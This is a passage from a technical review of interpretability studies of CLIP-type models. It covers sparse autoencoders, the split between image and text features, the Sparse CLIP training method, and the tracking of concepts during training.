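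*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores also fail to separate trained language models from ones with random weights. One possible reason is that even an untrained network passes on patterns from its input. An SAE trained on an untrained image encoder might similarly find features for colours or edges, which would look meaningful but reveal nothing about what CLIP learned. The four CLIP studies do not include an untrained encoder as a control in their main experiments.

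Korznikov and colleagues repeated part of their check on CLIP. They compared the features of Prisma's SAEs for four layers of ViT-B/32 to those of untrained SAEs with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had more coherent images, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They judged the features by eye, without scores, and did not include the partly trained baselines that did so well on language models, so the comparison is weak evidence either way for CLIP.

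### Stabler dictionaries and tests on real images

Archetypal SAEs address the instability. They require each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one, whereas an ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including where no real activation lies. *Archetypal SAE* compares this approach with five other ways of learning a dictionary on four vision models. Older methods were more stable than standard SAEs but reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the archetypal constraint made SAEs more stable. Stability makes a finding easier to reproduce but doesn't show that it is correct.

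Another reply is to test whether features have the effects their labels predict. The editing results show that this is not enough if the intervention also goes through the SAE, because the nearly random decoder did as well as the trained one. Joseph and colleagues' typographic experiment is more informative because it measures performance on separate sets of attacked images. Adding a random-dictionary SAE as a control would make it stronger.

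Dreyer and colleagues went further and changed the images themselves. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a medical CLIP model, to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Two of the most influential SAE features responded to a red or pink background and counted against melanoma. Making the photographs redder lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if it used the background cue.

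This result doesn't depend on whether the SAE describes the model correctly, because the test needs only the images and the classifier. The team then trained a new classifier on embeddings with random variation added along the direction for red. With this classifier, reddening the images lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

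## Whether CLIP's image and text features are shared

The SAEs in the previous section were trained on images alone. An analyst can also train one SAE on image and caption embeddings together and look for shared features, such as a dog feature that is active both for photographs of dogs and for captions that mention them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* and found that almost every feature was active for only one kind of input. Later studies call this result a split dictionary. It could mean that CLIP represents a dog and the word "dog" differently, or it could be an artifact of the SAE. Four studies from 2026 address this question, and their findings partly conflict.

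### A dictionary in two halves

Papadimitriou and colleagues studied CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a vision-language model that learns by prediction instead of matching. They ran the MS-COCO dataset through each model and trained SAEs on the resulting 600,000 embeddings. For each feature $i$, with activation $z_i$, they computed a modality score:

$$
m_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}
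$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active only for images, 0 if it is active only for text, and 0.5 if it is equally active for both. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. When the team weighted each feature by its average activation, which they call its energy, almost all the weight was at 0 and 1.

They also checked whether the features reappear after retraining. Five SAEs with 4,096 features each, trained on SigLIP 2 from different random seeds, had an average cosine similarity of 0.16 between best-matching features. But 512 features carried about 99% of the energy, and for the top 512 of each run the similarity was 0.92. Most of the instability came from rarely used features, such as one for yaks. The strong features also stayed much the same when they varied the ratio of images to texts from 5:1 to 1:5, although they judged this by eye from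 two-dimensional maps.

All these runs minimised the same loss, however, so a bias in that loss would show up in every one of them.

### Bridges between the halves

A feature can be active only for images or only for text even though its direction barely distinguishes the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, though those of the strongest features often separated the two almost perfectly.

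The team attributes this to the SAE's cut-off. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.30 to stay active, and captions about bananas score 0.31 while photographs of bananas score 0.29. The feature then appears to respond only to text, although the two scores are nearly equal.

To find image features and text features that belong together, the team defined a bridge score for each pair:

$$
B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)
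$$

The expectation averages over matching image-caption pairs and is large if feature $i$ is active for the image when feature $j$ is active for the caption. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the two feature directions. In CLIP, a text feature for "banana" had bridges to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. Bridges often connect several features on each side, so image and text features do not simply match one to one.

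Apart from the SAE's offset, the bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between the rebuilt image and caption embeddings, so they divide up the quantity that CLIP uses for matching. One weakness is that the score does not use mismatched image-caption pairs. If one feature is active for nearly every photograph and another for nearly every caption, the two will be active together whatever the picture shows, and they will get a high bridge score if their directions happen to be similar.

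### Why reconstruction favours two features

Suppose an image has the embedding (1, 0.5), its caption has the embedding (1, −0.5), and the SAE can use only one active feature for each. A shared feature in the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 each. Two separate features, one along each embedding, reconstruct both exactly, so the loss is lower with separate features.

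The image and caption in this example match well, with a cosine of 0.6, yet their sparse codes (the lists of feature activations) share no active features. The bridge still captures the match. Each feature has an activation of about 1.118, and $1.118\times1.118\times0.6=0.75$, which is the dot product of the original embeddings. A split dictionary can therefore describe a model that links images and text well.

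If two features can be active at once, the dictionary can instead contain a shared direction (1, 0), an image-only direction (0, 1) and a text-only direction (0, −1). The image is then one unit of the shared feature plus half a unit of the image-only feature, and the caption is one unit of the shared feature plus half a unit of the text-only feature. This dictionary also reconstructs both embeddings exactly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish it from the split dictionary. A penalty on total activation would still favour the split dictionary, whose total is 1.12 per embedding, compared with 1.5 for the shared one. But if 1,000 concepts all had the same offset between modalities, the shared dictionary would need 1,002 features and the split one 2,000.

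*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the one-feature case. It assumes that each concept has one direction in images and another in text, and that concepts rarely occur together. If the SAE has enough features, giving each direction its own feature minimises the loss. If it has too few, it tends to merge nearby directions, which may belong to different concepts.

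### Rewarding shared features

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute part of the split to this bias of the SAE. They prove that whenever a split dictionary fits a set of well-matched pairs, another dictionary fits them with overlapping codes and at most one more active feature per embedding. But the proof adds one feature to the dictionary for every training pair. With millions of pairs, the added features would amount to a list of examples, so the theorem doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists.

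Their practical method adds a group-sparse term to the loss. For an image code $z$ and the matching caption's code $w$, it is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{gs}=\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}
$$

If both codes use the same feature with an activation of 1, the term equals $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. If they use different features, it equals 2, so sharing gives a lower loss. During training, the method also blocks the same random set of features for an image and its caption, so both must use the remaining features.

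Kaushik and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's ViT-B/16 with 8,192 features, 32 of them active at a time. They classified images by comparing each image's sparse code with the codes of the class captions, which works only if the image and caption codes overlap.

| Codes compared | CIFAR-10, % | CIFAR-100, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k SAE | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| With group-sparse loss | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
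| With group-sparse loss and blocking | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

Even the standard SAE does far better than guessing, so its dictionary was not completely split. The new loss clearly increases the overlap, but accuracy on ImageNet is still only a little over half of CLIP's. Part of the gain may also come from the offsets rather than the loss. The group-sparse SAE learns separate offsets for images and text, while Kaushik and colleagues define the standard SAE with only one. In the example above, subtracting (0, 0.5) from the image and (0, −0.5) from the caption makes them identical without the new loss.

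The split matters because analysts often name a feature after the text embedding closest to it. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier for blond hair on CLIP embeddings and looked up which features contributed most. The names included "cactus" and "heron" with the standard SAE, but were mostly phrases like "blonde woman" with the group-sparse SAE, which also point to the classifier's known reliance on gender.

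### One embedding, two correct dictionaries

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, assume that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in images and in text. They call this the Iso-Energy assumption. Their SAE selects features one at a time by matching pursuit, much as SITH selects words. A small extra term rewards similar codes for matching images and captions. This is a stronger condition than Iso-Energy because it favors agreement on each pair, not only equal averages.

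The team first tried the method on artificial embeddings that two different dictionaries reproduce exactly, one with shared features and one without. A setting determines which dictionary describes the data more naturally. When image and text directions clearly differed, the standard and aligned SAEs recovered the true activations about equally well, with similarities of 0.83 and 0.81, so the extra term had not introduced false shared features. When the directions were nearly identical, the standard SAE reached only 0.29 and the aligned one 0.52. A standard SAE can therefore separate image and text features that are shared in the data. But 0.52 is far from full recovery, so the aligned SAE isn't a reliable test of sharing either.

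They then trained both kinds on a million LAION embeddings from each of six models. One of their measures divides the image-caption alignment from features active in both modalities by the alignment from features active in only one. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, the extra term raised this ratio from 0.33 to 4.23, while explained variance fell only from 85.9% to 83.7%.

In Dhimoïla and colleagues' results, the ratio rose more than tenfold only for ViT-B/32, though they describe the rise as that large across models. In the other five models it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, and in four of those five it was above 1 even without the extra term.

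The type and size of the SAE matter about as much. For ViT-B/32, the kind of SAE that Papadimitriou and colleagues used gave a ratio of 0.97 with eight times as many features as dimensions and 20 features active. With 64 times as many features as dimensions and 50 active, it gave 2.71 on the same CLIP model, close to the aligned SAE's 2.69 at that size.

### What the modality gap consists of

Dhimoïla and colleagues study what the modality gap consists of, whereas earlier work studied its origin. In their aligned dictionaries, most features are active in both modalities with moderate energy. A few image-only and text-only features have very high energy and act almost like constant offsets. Weaker single-modality features represent things that exist only in images, such as bad cropping, or only in text, such as patterns of names.

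This throws some doubt on the energy-weighted scores of Papadimitriou and colleagues. If offsets have the highest energy, weighting by energy counts them most, even though they carry no information about the content of a picture. The weighting can't explain the whole split, because the unweighted scores also clustered at the extremes.

To test their account, Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted all features active in only one modality, then measured how far each image and each caption lay from its tenth-nearest image. The two sets of distances nearly coincided, so the gap had almost closed. Moving the centres of the images and captions together, as Liang and colleagues had done, left the two sets of distances well apart and made performance worse. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues had found that a few coordinates account for most of the distance between the centres. Deleting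 those coordinates also harmed performance and left the gap open.

Deleting the single-modality features barely affected retrieval in five of the six models. In the sixth, ViT-B/32, recall fell by 0.125, compared with only 0.05 for a plain top-k SAE without the extra term. Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that all these results concern the SAE's reconstructions, not CLIP's original embeddings.

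If they are right, subtracting the average from each modality, as SpLiCE does, removes only the constant part of the gap. An analyst who then describes an image embedding in words may still be matching some image-only content to the nearest words. Adding text to images has the same problem. Dhimoïla and colleagues searched for a sapphire by adding the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby picture. The sum resembled no real image embedding, because it also contained text-only features. Across a set of such searches, keeping only the shared features of the added text reduced CLIP's score for unusual embeddings from 0.97 to 0.77, without harming retrieval on a fashion benchmark.

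### The same concept in different directions

Lee and colleagues reject the premise that a shared concept has a single direction. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings, then matched image features with text features that tend to be active for the same image-caption pairs. If CLIP had one direction per concept, matched features should have a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) near zero. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, the distances stayed clearly above zero, even for the most strongly correlated features.

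In a second test, they paired features using MS-COCO object labels instead of joint activity. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best detected it. The average cosine distance between the paired features was 0.511, a cosine similarity of about 0.49.

SAEs are unstable, so some distance would appear even if the directions were the same. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs trained from different seeds. Correlated features had an average distance of 0.168 between two image SAEs, 0.170 between two text SAEs and 0.560 between an image SAE and a text SAE. When both features in a pair were among the most stable 5%, the cross-modal distance fell to 0.27. Unreliable features therefore account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the contrastive loss aligns frequent concepts more strongly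 than rare ones. This would also explain the smaller distance between stable features, since frequent features tend to be more stable.

Their argument for a link to the modality gap is weaker. They prove that if matching embeddings have an average cosine below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in image and text embeddings. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, which would keep the cosine below 1 even if every concept had the same direction in both.

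Because they think the directions really differ, Lee and colleagues leave the two SAEs separate and only renumber the text features so that each lines up with its image partner. They compared this with both rival losses on CLIP's ViT-B/32:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first, % | ImageNet accuracy, % | Categories with matching features, of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 | 16 |
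| With Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 18 |
| With group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 | 5 |
| Two SAEs, renumbered | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 | 29 |

The group-sparse loss raises accuracy but worsens reconstruction, as Lee and colleagues' theory predicts. It also has the fewest matching categories, so codes can overlap across modalities without there being a clean "dog" feature for both. The poor result for the Iso-Energy loss is less informative, because Lee and colleagues added it to a top-k SAE, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues had used matching pursuit.

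With 64 active features instead of 32, the renumbered pair of SAEs did worse on ImageNet than the group-sparse SAE, reaching 19.3% compared with 33.0%. One-to-one pairing also seems too simple. In a single run, the correct caption ranked first 18.7% of the time with renumbering and 25.5% when the alignment could mix features. This fits the many-to-many bridges that Papadimitriou and colleagues had found.

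### Active in both, but with different meanings

Most of these measurements count a feature as shared if it is active for both images and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) give a reason for caution in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They studied internal layers of the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL, which processes image patches and words together, so their numbers don't apply to CLIP.

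A standard SAE on four of these layers had no obvious split between image and text features. Between 66% and 77% of the interpretable features were active for both images and text. But when language models summarised what each feature responded to, the image and text summaries agreed for only 29% to 33% of these features. One feature in the team's own SAE responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text.

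Their structured SAE groups neighbouring patches that attend to one another, which should roughly correspond to objects. It penalises features that are active in several groups and encourages the patches of one group to use the same few features. This raised the agreement in every layer, by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, but the method mainly removes questionable shared features and doesn't create more good ones. It made fewer features active in both modalities, and in layer 15 their share fell from 68.1% to 40.4%. Multiplying this share by the agreement rate shows that features with one consistent meaning in both modalities fell from about 22% of the interpretable features to 14%. They also became rarer in layers 10 and 20, and slightly more common only in layer 5.

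Kaushik and colleagues partly checked whether CLIP features have the same meaning in images and text by extending Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score to compare images with texts. Their group-sparse SAEs had many more high-scoring features than the standard SAE.

### Separating CLIP from the dictionary

The three 2026 studies of CLIP-type models agree that a standard SAE's split between image and text features is poor evidence about CLIP, because the training loss can produce it even when images and captions match well. The split isn't inevitable in contrastive models. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), a model trained to make its own embeddings sparse, has mostly shared features by the same modality scores. The disagreement is between Dhimoïla and colleagues, who describe CLIP as shared directions plus some single-modality features, and Lee and colleagues, who think the directions themselves differ.

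Reconstruction error can't settle this. Merging two directions with a cosine of 0.49 into one feature loses about a quarter of their squared length, by Lee and colleagues' formula. The aligned SAE lost only about two percentage points of explained variance in ViT-B/32, which seems to be evidence against such large differences. But it had 20 active features per embedding, and some of these could compensate for a merged feature's error, as the image-only direction did in the example.

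The embeddings may therefore not determine whether CLIP has "one dog feature or two", since both descriptions can be exact. An analyst can still test, without an SAE, whether a concept moves image and text embeddings in the same direction. One could take many photographs before and after adding a hat, and many captions with and without the word "hat", and average the change in the embedding for each modality. Subtraction cancels any constant offset between images and text. The cosine between the two average changes measures how far the directions agree.

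Noise would lower this cosine, so it needs a benchmark. Splitting the photographs into two halves and comparing their average changes shows how much agreement to expect within one modality, and the captions can be split the same way. If images and text agree as closely as the halves do, the differences that Lee and colleagues found come mostly from their SAEs, but if they agree much less across many concepts, the difference is in CLIP. The edits must change little besides the hat, since traces of the editing software would add an image-only component to every change.

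Testing the claim that shared features account for all of CLIP's image-text matching requires intervening on CLIP's original embeddings. An analyst could remove the directions that an SAE marks as image-only or text-only, leave the rest of each embedding unchanged rather than replace it with the SAE's reconstruction, and measure how much retrieval accuracy falls compared with removing random directions of equal variance. Repeating the procedure with an aligned SAE trained on shuffled captions would show how many "shared" features the training method produces when the paired images and captions have no shared meaning.

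## CLIP studied while it is being trained

An SAE fitted to embeddings from a trained CLIP model tends to learn separate features for images and text, and the SAE's training loss can cause this split. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train CLIP from scratch to produce sparse embeddings, so each number in an embedding can serve as a feature without an SAE. Running the training themselves also let them examine the same features at five stages of training.

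### A wide output without negative numbers

Qin and colleagues widened the output of the projection at the end of each encoder and added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In their main models, which have a ViT-L/14 image encoder, an embedding has 55,296 numbers instead of 768. More than 99% of the numbers in an embedding are zero in the trained models, even though the loss doesn't penalize active features.

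*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a ReLU can have this effect. In an ordinary embedding, positive and negative terms in a dot product can cancel. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of $1-1=0$, although both use both dimensions. A ReLU removes negative values, so nothing cancels and the dot product is zero only if no feature is active in both vectors. Contrastive training lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs, so it tends to make the features that are active for captions about cars inactive for a photograph of a dog.

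The ReLU also gives individual dimensions a meaning that they otherwise lack. Rotating all of an ordinary model's embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the loss is the same for any choice of axes. With a ReLU, most rotations are ruled out because they would make some values negative. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU can't output the second.

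For a simplified contrastive loss, Wang and colleagues prove that non-negative training is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by a product of two non-negative matrices. Under certain assumptions about the data, the solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the features. One assumption is that every underlying category has at least one example that belongs to no other category. They only sketch the extension to image-text training, so for CLIP the theory is a reason to expect sparse features but does not guarantee them. In their experiments on models trained only on images, about 90% of the dimensions were zero for a given image.

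Qin and colleagues first tried the two changes, a ReLU and a wider output, on small ViT-B/32 models trained on 15 million image-text pairs. The ReLU alone lowered accuracy, while the wider output alone didn't raise it and left every feature active. With both changes, accuracy rose as the output grew wider. Two standard ways of forcing sparsity, a penalty on activity and a rule that keeps the top 512 features, gave lower accuracy than the ReLU. Both cut the number of active features from the start of training, which may leave the model too little capacity to learn with, while the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

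The temperature also controlled sparsity. When the team lowered the cap on the factor that multiplies the cosines (100 in OpenAI's models), fewer features stayed active. The team can't fully explain this. One plausible reason is that a smaller factor requires larger differences in cosine, and one way to get them is for mismatched pairs to share fewer features. For a matching caption to score 10 points above a wrong one, its cosine must be 0.1 higher if the factor is 100, and 0.25 higher if it is 40. At a cap of 20, accuracy fell substantially.

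### Accuracy compared with a dense model

For the full-scale runs, the team trained ViT-L/14 models on all 2.2 billion pairs in the MetaCLIP collection for about six epochs, or passes through the data. The Sparse model had a cap of 50, and Sparse+ had a cap of 40. An ordinary dense ViT-L/14 was the baseline. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features active | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
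| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six object benchmarks | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| – ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| – ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six specialised benchmarks | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Naming the object in a given box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Correct image ranked first for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
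| Correct caption ranked first for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can be interpretable without losing accuracy. The table supports a weaker claim, that the loss is small and depends on the task. Sparse averages half a point higher than the dense model on the six object benchmarks, but only because of ImageNet-A. On the other five, the dense model averages 76.6% and Sparse 76.4%.

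Both sparse models are better at naming single objects and worse at matching whole images with captions, and the sparser one loses more. The team suspects that sparse training makes the model focus on the main subject of a picture, while captions in the retrieval test usually mention several things. This fits the table, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing retrieval for captions that mention one object with those that mention many.

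The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues do not establish whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. They found at small scale that widening without a ReLU did not help, but this doesn't answer the question. Without the ReLU, the two projections and their dot product amount to little more than a single linear comparison, which the narrow version can already make. A better control would be a dense model with a ReLU layer of the same width, followed by a projection back to 768 dimensions.

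Memory also limits the width, because the processors have to exchange all the embeddings in a batch during training. On graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, the team could reach at most 72 times the usual width.

### Are the features clearer than an SAE's?

Qin and colleagues also report that their features are easier to interpret than those of SAEs trained afterwards. Their measure is Clarity, which comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues. For feature $i$, it is the average similarity between all pairs of images that activate the feature:

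$$
\text{Clarity}_i=\frac{1}{n_i(n_i-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\cos\big(e(x_j),e(x_k)\big)
$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of images that activate the feature, and $e(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ in a separate model, in this case OpenAI's CLIP. A model's score is the average over all features that at least two images activate. The team compared its models with two public SAEs: Prisma's for the last layer of a ViT-B/32, and one for the final embeddings of a much larger ViT-bigG/14.

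| Model | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, MetaCLIP images | Features active per ImageNet image | Features active on any ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, without features | 0.485 | 0.422 | – | – |
| Prisma's SAE (ViT-B/32) | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 | 45.1% |
| SAE on ViT-bigG/14 | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 | 41.0% |
| Sparse (ViT-L/14) | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 | 88.3% |
| Sparse+ (ViT-L/14) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 | 85.5% |

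The sparse models score highest on both sets of images. Prisma's SAE was trained on ImageNet and the sparse models were trained on MetaCLIP, so familiarity with the test images can't explain their lead on ImageNet. But every score is much closer to the value for arbitrary images than to 1. On ImageNet, Sparse+ exceeds that value by 0.074 and Prisma's SAE by 0.034.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse training, because the underlying models differ in size and training data. According to *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, the model card of a Prisma SAE for the same layer, the ViT-B/32 was trained on DataComp, another public dataset. Qin and colleagues, however, label the model as OpenAI's. Its ImageNet accuracy is 68.8%, about nine points below that of the dense ViT-L/14. A stronger model might have clearer features regardless of the method used to obtain them. Dreyer and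 colleagues found clearer units in a longer-trained ResNet-50 than in the standard version.

Clarity gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones, so it depends heavily on how many images a feature responds to. In the earlier example of Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, the feature scored 0.68 because the two dissimilar pairs of images got little weight. Clarity weights all three pairs equally, so the same feature gets only $(0.8+0.1+0.1)/3\approx0.33$.

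This matters because the SAEs are far less sparse. The table's figures imply that an active feature in Prisma's SAE responds to about 4.1% of ImageNet images on average, compared with about 0.7% for Sparse+. The model card shows a Prisma SAE for this layer with only 64 active features per image, which would have been a closer match. The threshold is also a problem because the team counted any activation above 0.001, a value that can mean different things in networks whose activations have different scales.

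The human evidence for Clarity comes from a narrower version of the score, which Dreyer and colleagues computed on about 30 of the images that activate a unit most strongly. Their measures correlated above 0.74 with the judgements of people recruited online. This doesn't show that people would agree with a score that includes thousands of weakly activating images.

The most informative comparison would use an SAE trained on the embeddings of the dense ViT-L/14 baseline, with the same number of features and the same number active. Until someone runs it, the claim that sparse training gives clearer features than an SAE is plausible but unproven. Dreyer and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty during training made units in smaller image classifiers clearer and less polysemantic, which gives the claim some independent support.

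A better argument for sparse training than Clarity is that an analyst can see exactly which features produced a match between an image and a caption. The cosine between the two is a sum over features, and each feature adds the product of its two scaled activations. Because the features are the embedding itself, there is no reconstruction error to reduce accuracy. Inserting Prisma's SAE did cause an accuracy loss of this kind, lowering its model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. However, the layers that compute the features are still as opaque as in any other CLIP model.

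### Naming and steering the features

Images and captions activate the same features, so Qin and colleagues name each feature after whichever of 98,619 words activates it most. A "dog" feature responds to photographs, logos and printed text. The top images of a "British" feature show currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. Qin and colleagues report that words and images fit closely for most features, but they give no rate. A rate would be useful because a feature can be active in both modalities and mean something different in each, as with Liao and colleagues' pug and "umpire" feature.

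The team tested the names indirectly with a steering experiment. They connected Sparse+ to Llama 3.1 8B and asked for the main subject of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found the features that the name of the correct class activates most in the text encoder, set those features to zero in the image embedding, and raised the features of another, randomly chosen class. The answers shifted from the correct class towards the new one. Because the features were selected using text but changed in image embeddings, this is good evidence that at least the strongest ones carry a similar meaning in both.

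The experiment made both edits at once, so it doesn't show how much effect the deletion had by itself. The editing also worked best with one or two features. When the team raised many features to high values, the language model often produced abnormally long, broken answers.

### How features change during training

Qin and colleagues examined Sparse+ after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100% of its training. At each point, they listed the words and images that activated each feature most. Most features already responded to both modalities at 1%, and the distribution of modality scores looked much like the final one. They conclude that concepts usually start out multimodal rather than as separate image and text features that merge later.

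However, by 1% of this run the model had already trained on about 130 million image-text pairs, a third of the number in OpenAI's dataset, so any earlier merging would be missed. Features were also active about ten times as often at 1% as at the end, and a feature that responds to a large share of inputs will tend to respond to both images and text whatever it represents. The examples at 1% do show words that fit the images, so frequency doesn't fully explain the overlap. A checkpoint from the start would show how much of the overlap exists before training.

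At least one feature instead began as an image-only feature for a group of sports pictures. It later narrowed to football and finally came to respond to the footballer Lionel Messi in both images and text.

Other features changed subject during training. Feature 40397 responded most to "goatee" early on, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and at the end to the footballer David Beckham. Feature 10884 went from eye make-up to conjunctivitis, but still responded to some pictures of make-up. The "dog rose" feature started with red fruits and various animals, narrowed to rose hips, and then came to represent the flower, though it still responded to the hips.

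A feature can stop representing a concept that the model still recognises. At about the stage when feature 40397 switched from Gosling to Beckham, another feature began to represent Gosling. To learn what the model could recognise at a given time, we therefore have to track the concept rather than a numbered feature. The finished weights contain a feature for each man, but they don't show that the Beckham feature once represented Gosling.

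These histories come from a single run, and the team chose them as striking examples. The team doesn't report how many features changed subject or whether a second run would produce the same sequence, and it can't say whether new knowledge or random noise drives the changes. The last interval runs from 30% to 100% of training, so a feature could have changed several times within it.

Qin and colleagues caution that insights from their sparse models don't transfer directly to existing dense CLIP models. The ReLU and the wide output affect the features, so how a Beckham feature developed in Sparse+ isn't evidence about how OpenAI's CLIP learned to recognise Beckham.

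### Following concepts in an ordinary CLIP model

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) followed a standard dense CLIP model through training. They trained it from scratch on MS-COCO, CC3M and CC12M, public datasets with only about 15 million captioned images in total. A dense model has no ready-made features to track, so they started from a fixed list of 1,000 concepts, such as "zebra" or "salad", each defined by images in which people had marked that object.

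For each concept, they recorded the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ that a layer produces for $m=50$ of its images. They then summarised the region these vectors occupy by a central direction $a$, called the axis, and an angular width $s_a$, called the span:

$$
a=\frac{\bar r}{\lVert\bar r\rVert},\quad \bar r=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert},\qquad s_a=\max_i\big(1-\cos(x_i,a)\big)
$$

Three images at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees have their axis at 30 degrees. The outer two lie 30 degrees away from it, so the span is $1-\cos30^\circ\approx0.13$. The lengths of the shortest and longest vectors set two further limits, and the region within all these limits is the "capsule" of the title.

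The team fitted capsules at five of the image encoder's twelve blocks (layers) and at six checkpoints, starting from epoch 10 because concepts have no meaningful axis in a randomly initialised network. The spans widened during training in blocks 2 to 8, but in the last block the average span shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28, which means that the farthest image of a concept moved from about 67 degrees off the axis to about 44. This narrowing occurred across the whole range of concepts.

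The axes rotated at every depth. For the individual concepts that the team plotted in the last block, the cosine distance between the axis at epoch 10 and the final one was 0.65 to 0.87, a rotation of 70 to 82 degrees. The choice of images can't explain this, since two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 images of the same concept differ by only 0.014 on average. When Tang and colleagues followed a finished multimodal model, Qwen2-VL, through reinforcement learning on questions about images, the axes moved by about 0.026 in the last layer and hardly at all in earlier ones. Broad reorganisation may therefore happen mainly during the first training, which would fit the CLIP studies in which fine-tuning mostly reused existing directions and features.

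A rotated axis is weak evidence that the concept itself has changed, though. Rotating all embeddings together leaves every comparison between them unchanged, and later layers can adjust to a rotation in an earlier one. The rotation here was fairly uniform across concepts, ranging from 2.36 to 2.92 when summed over the five blocks, as one would expect if much of it were common to all images. Tracking the angles between pairs of concept axes would remove this common part.

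The narrower spans have a similar weakness, because a concept's region can shrink just because all images move closer together. Tang and colleagues have a measure that could help distinguish this from better separation of the concept. They take equal numbers of images with and without the concept and calculate what share of those inside its capsule show it. In a finished CLIP ViT-B/32, this share was only 55% averaged over the layers, where 50% would mean no separation. Separation improved towards the last layers of several finished image encoders, but the analysis of the training run doesn't include this measure.

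Tang and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for further work. The most useful one for CLIP is that the last block changes in the opposite direction from the middle ones, which the final spans alone could not show. The method can only follow concepts listed in advance, so it would not have found a feature that passed from Gosling to Beckham. It works on any dense model with saved checkpoints, including the larger open CLIP models whose checkpoints Nezhurina and colleagues released. Those checkpoints would show whether the pattern holds with more data. Counting the unrelated images inside each capsule at those checkpoints would also show whether concepts really separate in the last block.

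## What a finished model cannot show about its own origins

Some of Sparse CLIP's features changed what they represented during training, but this could not be seen in the final weights. Some researchers think this problem is general, and that people who study only finished models will mistake what a network happens to contain for what it needs. Most of their evidence comes from language models and ordinary image classifiers, so working out how much of their argument applies to CLIP takes some care.

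### A structure does not reveal why it arose

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that analysts who look only at a network's final state can come up with pleasing but wrong stories. She compares them to Europeans who for centuries saw a bird that raised a cuckoo chick as a generous host. Without the theory of evolution, it was hard to recognise the bird as the victim of a parasite.

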